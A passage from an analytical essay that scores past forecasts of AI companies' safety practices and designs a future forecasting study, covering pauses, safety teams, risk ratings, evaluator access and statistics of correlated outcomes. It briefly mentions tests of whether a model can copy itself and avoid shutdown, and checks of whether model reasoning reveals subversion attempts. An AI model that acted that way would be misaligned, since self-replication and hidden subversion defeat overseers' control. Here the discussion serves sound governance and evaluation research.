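OpenAI's clause was five years old when the question opened, so someone who predicted that no company would change anything would have been right in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception is OpenAI's board, which formed a safety and security committee in May 2024. Whether that counts depends on the wording, since in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored OpenAI 0% on having a dedicated risk committee at management level. Some of the noes may also be wrong, because a company can rehearse for an emergency without telling anyone.

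The forecasters did well on the merge-and-assist question, though they only had to expect the companies to carry on as they were. Metaculus gave them a baseline score of 86.3, the score for putting about 91% on the right answer the whole time.

Forecasters have also been right to doubt that companies would pause. Metaculus' *Labs pausing large training runs* (2024) asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause on all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. A pause of any length would have counted, according to the full rule in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a copy of the question on a site where users bet play money. None of the three companies announced one. The Metaculus forecast was 2.5% soon after the question opened in March 2024 and 0.1% by about October 2025. The earlier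 forecast is more impressive, because by October fewer than three months were left. It is also closer to the kind of forecast a researcher needs when choosing a project that will take years.

Forecasters thought a less drastic pause was much more likely. In Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments*, they put the chance that those commitments would make Anthropic delay more powerful systems for at least a month at 21%. The person who wrote the question planned to settle it by agreeing on an answer with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

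Two other questions were about companies making statements. Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026* asked whether three frontier companies would jointly commit to limiting what their AI could do. An early forecast was 10%, and the question resolved no. Altman and Brockman's call for limits came too late to count, and was a proposal rather than a joint commitment. RyanBeck's (2023) *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* asked how many of those developers would say before 2025 that they intended to follow the G7's code of conduct for AI. The answer was one. Stating an intention takes almost no effort, so this is slight evidence that companies don't do something just because it is easy.

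The most surprising result is that Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* resolved yes, after standing at 50% for 2026 at one point and at 64% by about September 2025. How strongly this counts against the expectation that nearly every company will take simple precautions depends on what "leading" means. *Metaculus launches Future of AI series* traces the series, which included questions about safety teams, to *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list by the consultancy Arb Research. The list counts a company as leading if it has done a training run in the past two years using at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest run so far. If Metaculus kept this definition, the company without a safety team may have been far from the frontier.

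Whether a company has "no safety team" can also be hard to judge. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. If a company did this with its only safety team, it would no longer have one, but people there might still be doing the work.

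Four questions on company conduct have both a probability and an outcome, including Metaculus' *LLM passes ARA before 2025*, where forecasters put the chance of a training pause over a dangerous capability at 1%. ARA (autonomous replication and adaptation) is a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. The 1% applied if no model passed an ARA test, and none did. Four questions are too few for a Brier score to mean much. The question about safety teams alone would account for more than nine-tenths of the total error, because forecasters gave the other three events low probabilities and none of them happened.

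We can learn quite a lot from these questions about whether forecasters expected pauses and committees. But none of the questions is about AI-assisted evaluation, adversarial training or debate, so we can learn almost nothing about whether forecasters could have predicted which simple methods would end up in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's risk ratings

Metaculus and Manifold users aren't necessarily part of the safety community. The 421 people who answered the 2025 survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, are probably closer to it. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

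Four of the survey's questions were about the risk ratings OpenAI gives its own models. OpenAI rated each model on four kinds of risk, from low to critical, before accounting for its safeguards. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium by the end of 2025, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three increases happened. The fourth question, on persuasion, had a median forecast of 40% but was never resolved, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

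The answer to each of these questions was yes only if a model became more dangerous and OpenAI said so, so respondents had to predict both capability and conduct. Epoch AI thinks the low forecast for weapons came mainly from underestimating how much models would help people without expertise, but that some respondents may also have overrated OpenAI's incentive to hide an increase. The survey's question about a test of hacking ability shows another sign of overrating such incentives. Many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because of the scrutiny that would follow. The median forecast for the top score was 62%, and the actual figure was 82%.

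People close to the safety community may have been too cynical about disclosure, at least in this case. The evidence is thin because only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. A six-person forecast on Metaculus that January also gave the weapons question a 27% probability, so the survey respondents weren't the only ones to make this mistake.

If companies adopt a defence only once their models are dangerous enough to need it, as Google DeepMind did with jailbreaks, then anyone who underestimates capabilities will also expect the defence later than it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, found this sort of underestimate in a large tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its report on 38 resolved questions from the tournament, shows that experts gave a 25% chance to the score that AI models later reached on MMLU, a broad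 test of knowledge. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record on other subjects, gave it 7.2%. The institute's newer project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys experts every month but is too new to have much of a track record.

Surveys could ask directly about company practice, but AI Digest's next survey, the best placed to do so, focuses on other topics. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists these as benchmark scores, revenues, uplift (how much AI helps people do things) and public opinion.

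### Promises that are hard to turn into questions

One reason for the shortage is that companies word their commitments loosely. *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts* describes an attempt to write a forecasting question about whether companies would break their safety commitments. Google DeepMind's framework listed protections that "may" apply. Anthropic promised security that would make theft by non-state attackers "unlikely", without saying how unlikely or in whose opinion.

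The essay proposes counting something as a commitment only if the company writes that it "will" or "shall" do it, or commits to it, and makes it a condition of going ahead. Under this rule, a company would break a commitment by failing to keep it or by formally weakening it. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite would therefore probably count as a break, although Anthropic announced the change openly. A forecaster who counted only secret violations could reasonably have given a much lower probability than one who used this rule, and both could have been right under their own definitions.

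A promise to publish something is easier to check. METR notes that sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish a safety framework and that four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025. A forecast that all twenty would do so by then would have been wrong about eight, even though publishing a document is one of the easier things a company can promise to do.

### What experts think companies should do

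People sometimes treat agreement about good practice as evidence of what companies are about to do. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. On average, 85% agreed with each statement. For seven statements, including those on outside audits of models and testing for dangerous capabilities, 98% agreed. Notifying other companies was the only practice without majority support.

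The survey never asked how likely any of this was. We can see the difference because the statements included having a board risk committee and practising an emergency response plan, which are also Metaculus questions from five months later. Most experts thought companies should do both. By January 2025 the three companies had managed one yes out of a possible six. (The survey also included pausing when a company detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but a company that detected none had nothing to pause for, so the noes there don't show that anyone ignored the advice.)

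The contrast is sharper for outside testing. Metaculus' *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024) covers 17 companies, not including OpenAI or Anthropic. An early forecast gave Google DeepMind a 50% chance, Microsoft 25%, Meta 14%, and most of the others 5% or less. The 17 probabilities add up to an expected total of about 1.6 companies. The survey and the forecasts involved different people and somewhat different practices, but their results are consistent, because a person can be certain that every company should let outsiders test its models and still expect fewer than two of the 17 to do it.

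Company staff agreed with the statements more than any other group, averaging 1.54 on a scale from -2 to 2, compared with 1.16 for academics. Their agreement doesn't necessarily mean that their employers were about to act, because the people who answer a survey about safety practices may not be the people who decide what a company spends its time on. Agreeing also took little effort, since the typical respondent finished the 50 statements in 11 minutes.

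### Which forecasts people remember

The predictions people still discuss aren't a fair sample of the ones researchers have made. LessWrong lists Critch's post among its best of 2020. Shlegeris's forecast is memorable partly because he was announcing that he had changed his mind. A similar post by someone less well known, or one that turned out to be dull, would be much harder to find.

Forecasters can look much better than they are if people prefer to quote their successes. Suppose researchers make 100 predictions and half come true. If people later quote 30% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they will quote 15 successes and 5 failures, and the researchers will seem right 75% of the time. The bias can also run the other way, since critics have good reason to keep quoting failed predictions.

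Forecasting websites keep failed forecasts public, so they are less prone to this problem, but people still choose the questions. Question writers tend to ask about dramatic events, such as pauses, that usually don't happen, which rewards forecasters who always answer no. Questions can also disappear because of a company's actions, as the persuasion question did. If companies are more likely to drop a category or rewrite a promise when it becomes inconvenient, the remaining questions will make them look more predictable than they are.

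In the table, "right" for a forecast with a probability means only that the outcome was the one forecasters thought more likely.

| Forecast | Date | Probability | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah: researchers will fix safety problems, not just hack around them | 2019 | None | Companies act on some problems once they look serious, often with filters | Partly right, but too vague to score |
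| Critch: preference learning goes from 1 to 0 for neglect by 2030 | Nov 2020 | None | In wide use | On course |
| Critch: interpretability goes from 6 to 2 | Nov 2020 | None | Less neglected, mainly at Anthropic | Probably on course |
| Critch: accountability goes from 7 to 5 | Nov 2020 | None | Still weak at most companies | Probably on course |
| Shlegeris: companies will use simple adversarial training, debate and AI-assisted evaluation | April 2022 | None | Two of the three in released models, with no public evidence of debate | Mostly right |
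| Schuett and colleagues: companies should adopt 50 practices | Spring 2023 | None | Mixed | Not a forecast |
| Metaculus: a company pauses training over a dangerous capability | Before 2025 | 1% | No | Right |
| Metaculus: three companies jointly commit to limit capabilities before 2026 | 2024 | 10% | No | Right |
| Metaculus: one of three companies pauses large training runs before 2026 | March 2024, then Oct 2025 | 2.5%, then 0.1% | No | Right |
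| Metaculus: a leading company has no safety team in 2026 | Sept 2025 | 64% | Yes | Right, under a possibly broad definition |
| AI Digest: OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rises in 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 60% | Yes | Right |
| AI Digest: OpenAI's autonomy rating rises | Around the start of 2025 | 65% | Yes | Right |
| AI Digest: OpenAI's weapons rating rises | Around the start of 2025 | 30% | Yes | Wrong |
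| AI Digest: OpenAI's persuasion rating rises | Around the start of 2025 | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | Void |
| Greenblatt: a company succeeds at high-assurance safety cases, if it builds and uses expert-level AI within four years | 2025 | Under 20% | Nobody has built such AI yet | Too early to score |
| Karnofsky: no frontier company will pause or slow down much on its own because of a safety framework | Feb 2026 | None | None has | Right so far |

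## What test could settle the disagreement?

No recorded forecast about simple methods does all three of the following: name the companies, give a probability and set a date. Researchers could start collecting forecasts that do so in January 2027. The hard part would be writing questions that somebody can settle afterwards.

"Companies will use AI-assisted evaluation" would be too easy a forecast, because eight of the nine companies compared earlier had already used some form of the method in a released model by the end of 2025. The question has to be about every flagship model. It also has to require safety to be one of the grading criteria, because companies often use AI graders only to make answers more helpful.

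The table gives a workable version of the question, a second question about a cheap measure with no commercial benefit, and a third about a costly measure. Forecasters would answer each question separately for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, giving 27 probabilities. A "flagship" is a model that, on the day it is released, is the most capable general-purpose model the company offers the public. If a company releases no flagship model in 2027, the first two questions are void for that company.

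| | AI-assisted evaluation | Canary strings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company has to do | Use an AI model's judgments, with safety among the criteria, in training every flagship model it releases in 2027 | Remove documents containing canary strings from the training data of every flagship model it releases in 2027 | Keep a finished flagship model from general customers for at least 30 days because of a safety finding, without a government order |
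| Deadline | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2028 |
| Evidence for yes | A technical report, a signed answer or an outside assessor's finding | A signed answer, and no flagship model reproduces a listed string | A public statement that gives the reason and the dates |
| Evidence for no | The same sources | A flagship model reproduces a listed string with web search off | No such statement by the deadline |
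| If the company says nothing | Unresolved | Unresolved, unless a model reproduces a string | No |

Filtering out documents with canary strings takes very little work, and no customer will pay extra for it. It may even put a company at a slight disadvantage, since a model that has seen the test questions gets higher scores. Outsiders can catch some failures to filter. The strings are long and random, so a model that reproduces one almost certainly saw it in training. But a model that can't reproduce one may just not have memorized it, so a yes also requires a signed answer from the company.

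Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 would have counted as a yes on the third question. A question about halting development would be closer to what Greenblatt discussed, but forecasters would probably put the chance of a halt at around 1%, as they did with some earlier questions about pauses. Even if the right figure were 5% for each company, there would be a 63% chance that none of the nine halted, so the result would do little to show which figure was better.

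### What to do about silence

Suppose six of the nine companies use AI-assisted evaluation in the required way, but only five of them say so. The other three don't use it and say nothing. If the organisers leave out the four silent companies, adoption looks like five out of five. If they count silence as a no, it looks like five out of nine. Neither matches the true figure of six out of nine, so the organisers should publish both results.

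They could also ask forecasters how likely a company is to disclose that it uses the method, if it does. A forecaster who thinks a company is 95% likely to use the method and 60% likely to say so if it does should put the chance of public confirmation at 57%. Without the second number, nobody could tell whether a low forecast of public confirmation came from doubt that the company would use the method or doubt that it would disclose it.

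A fixed questionnaire would reduce the number of cases where a company doesn't say whether it took a safety measure. The Future of Life Institute (2025) questionnaire allowed companies to tick "no" if they had commissioned no outside testing before release, or tick "yes" and name the testers. OpenAI ticked "yes" and named the US and UK government institutes and three private groups. Counting silence as a "no" is safer for costly measures, because a company that gives up a month of sales for safety will usually want people to know.

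### Who should make the forecasts

Safety researchers outside the companies should answer all 27 questions, and so should company staff and skilled forecasters with no stake in the result.

If staff do better than outside researchers, the likely reason is private information. The organisers can check this by comparing each employee's forecasts about their own employer with the same person's forecasts about the other eight companies. If the two sets are equally accurate, being on the inside isn't helping much. (Loyalty could spoil this comparison, as could an employee who is in a position to decide the outcome.)

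Comparing outside safety researchers with the skilled forecasters is harder, because the researchers both know more about the subject and care more about the answer. To separate these effects, the organisers could pick half of the skilled forecasters at random and have safety researchers brief them at length. If the briefed half predicted better than both the unbriefed half and the researchers, then knowledge helps, and the researchers' stake in the answer probably makes their predictions worse.

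All of them should also have to beat the simple prediction that every company will carry on as before, which would have done well on the Metaculus questions about company practices.

### How much can nine companies show?

If a forecaster gives 90% to each of 20 outcomes and only 14 happen, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.25, the same as for saying 50% every time. If 90% was right for each outcome and the outcomes were independent, 14 or fewer would happen only about 1% of the time, so this result would be good evidence of overconfidence.

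But company decisions aren't independent. If every pair of n outcomes has a correlation of r, the outcomes carry about as much information as n/(1+(n−1)r) independent ones. With 20 outcomes and a correlation of 0.3, that is 20/6.7, or about 3. In one standard model of correlated outcomes (the beta-binomial), a well-calibrated forecaster would now get 14 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so a score that low could easily be bad luck.

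A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme. The earlier invented example, in which nine companies usually followed an industry standard, works out at about 0.2.

At 0.3, nine companies deciding about one method are worth 2.6 independent outcomes. Ninety companies would be worth only 3.2, and no number of companies could get past 3.3. So it hardly matters that the field has only nine companies, and the organisers should add methods instead. Eight methods at nine companies would give 72 outcomes, worth about 21 independent ones if the methods have nothing to do with each other. (They will have something to do with each other, since one new law or one change of management can affect several at once.)

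With 21 independent outcomes, the standard error on a 90% success rate is about 6.5 percentage points. The study would probably detect the error if someone predicted 90% when the right figure was 70%, but it could easily miss the error if the right figure was 80%. Distinguishing 95% from 90% is much harder. The study would need 76 independent outcomes, or about 29 methods, for that gap to equal two standard errors, and even then it would have only about an even chance of detecting the error. This is a serious limitation because dropping from 95% to 90% doubles the value of promoting a method.

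More forecasters won't solve this, since they would all be forecasting the same outcomes. A small study might be better at testing whether forecasters can tell which companies won't adopt a method. If a new standard makes all nine companies more likely to adopt a method, the overall adoption rate rises, but a forecaster who correctly ranked Mistral as less likely to adopt it than Anthropic would still be right.

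### Facts that only the company knows

Anyone can try to get a model to output a canary string, but outsiders can't see how a company graded its training data unless the company lets them. Anthropic and OpenAI have been letting a few outsiders see this since autumn 2026.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's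 other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

A separate assessment that METR began before these arrangements gives an idea of how much redaction can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

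That loss matters to anyone who wants to judge METR's reasoning. It would matter much less to a forecasting study, which needs the assessor to publish only "yes", "no" or "could not establish" for each question. The organisers could agree on the wording with the assessor and the company in advance.

They would also have to agree on who decides the answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A question about that threshold could therefore get a different answer depending on whether Anthropic or METR decided it.

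Assessors' findings can also be too imprecise to score a forecast. For example, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, contrasts this with Greenblatt's expectation that the speed-up this year would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Greenblatt's estimate was probably too low, but its upper end meets the bottom of METR's range, and METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI.

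On 16 November, OpenAI announced more restrictive agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of these organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

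thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that also limit what Apollo can publish. Apollo can't use what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

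In September, Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access". A safety researcher whom OpenAI later fired called this "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to.

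These limits matter more for some questions than for others. Apollo will examine training data and records of changes to training, and will test several claims, including that a model's reasoning would reveal any attempt at subversion. That could help settle whether OpenAI leaves written reasoning alone, which outsiders have had no way to check. Transluce plans a second assessment in early 2027 that should help answer the question about delays by covering how test results affect decisions to release models. But as thezvi points out, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

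Assessors also have limited time. Three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and relied heavily on AI agents to get through the material. Greenblatt, one of the three, found that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An assessor in that position should be allowed to answer "could not establish".

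The bigger problem is that seven of the nine companies have no such arrangement. With a correlation of 0.3, two companies provide the equivalent of only 1.5 independent outcomes per method. The exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is more promising, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If METR repeats it, the test's organisers could ask METR to add a few questions about adoption. That would still leave out all three Chinese companies.

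### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose forecasters give xAI a 10% chance of filtering out canary strings, and a campaigner who reads this persuades the company to do it. The 10% may have been right for a world without the campaign, but it will now score badly. A confident forecast that a company will adopt a method can also do damage, if people who would have pushed for the method decide they needn't bother.

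Assessment can also change what a company does. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report because it expected Anthropic to change the report. A company that knows an assessor will ask about its AI graders may start using them properly just before the visit.

The organisers could seal the forecasts until the deadline, but then nobody choosing a project in 2027 could use them. As a compromise, they could publish the forecasts for a random half of the methods and seal the rest. If companies adopted more of the methods with published forecasts, publication might be the reason. With only four methods in each half, though, the difference would have to be very large to be good evidence of that.

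Companies may also adopt a method in name only. A company could use an AI grader on a few hundred answers, mention this in its technical report, and be counted as having adopted the method. The organisers could require that AI graders make a minimum share of the judgments used in training on open-ended tasks, such as a tenth, but only an assessor could check whether a company had met that minimum.

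They could also ask forecasters to divide 100% among the levels of adoption. Someone might put 10% on a company only studying a method, 15% on using it in one released model, 65% on using it in every flagship model, and 10% on using it as fully as its designers intended. This would test both of Shlegeris's 2022 claims, that companies would use the methods and that they might not push them to their limits.

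### Finding the cruxes first

Before choosing the questions, the organisers could bring together people who disagree and ask what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI over the next century. An earlier tournament of the institute's had found large disagreements between experts and generalist forecasters.

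Participants looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that ought to shift people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. For each possible crux, they estimated that chance twice, once assuming the event happened and once assuming it didn't. One crux was whether an outside evaluator would find that an AI model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown.

The same approach would work for company behaviour. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that nearly every company will make full use of some method by 2032, and Ben thinks the chance is 30%. Ana also gives an 80% chance that most companies will be filtering out canary strings by the end of 2027, because she expects companies to do anything easy. Ben gives this 20%, because he thinks busy staff will never get round to it.

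| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| If most companies filter | 94% | 70% | 24 points |
| If they don't | 74% | 20% | 54 points |

The gap shrinks either way because Ana and Ben expect different results. If they had given the canary question the same probability, the gap would have stayed at 60 points on average, however important they thought the answer was. A useful crux therefore has to be a question they already disagree about.

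The two groups in the institute's project did not move much towards each other. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The institute expected that resolving one of the best short-term cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. The groups were closer about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

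Disagreements about what companies will do should be easier to reduce than disagreements about a catastrophe in 2100, for which an event in 2030 is only indirect evidence. Ana and Ben disagree partly about whether companies will filter their training data in 2027, so what companies do that year is direct evidence. They might still disagree about full use, since that may depend on how companies behave once their systems are far more powerful.

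### Deciding in advance what would count

Evidence other than forecasts could also help. In 2019, Shah suggested to AI Impacts that historical case studies and analyses of AI researchers could change his mind about how those researchers handle problems, which he saw as an important source of his disagreement with others. But he couldn't really imagine what would convince him that AI systems would turn on people without having tried to deceive them earlier.

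Historical cases from other industries would get around the shortage of AI companies, because those industries have thousands of firms. But either side could easily choose cases that support its view. It would be fairer to take every practice recommended in an old computer security guide, perhaps 40 of them, and find out how many firms had adopted each one five years later and whether a law or campaign had pushed them to do so.

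To test predictions about AI researchers, someone could list every fault that companies described in their 2026 system cards and check a year later whether the company had retrained the model, added a filter or done nothing. Shah's prediction that researchers would fix problems and not just hack around them is too vague to score, but this test would measure something close to it.

In 2025 Greenblatt advised people who disagreed with him about safety cases, and whose decisions depended on the answer, to write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. He wanted to reduce status quo bias and "frog boiling", in which people fail to notice a large change because it comes in small steps. Companies weakened their promises to pause through such small steps. In 2023, someone could have written that they would stop relying on Anthropic's promise if the company made it easier to relax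 its safeguards in response to a careless rival. They would have had to reconsider in 2024, two years before Anthropic dropped the promise.

Writing down numbers also helps. A researcher who thinks there is a 90% chance that companies will handle problems well might decide to raise that to 94% if companies properly fix at least half of the listed faults, and lower it to 78% if they don't. Those numbers are consistent only if the researcher thinks companies are 75% likely to fix that many, since 0.75 × 94 + 0.25 × 78 = 90. If every result the researcher can think of would raise the estimate, it should already be higher.
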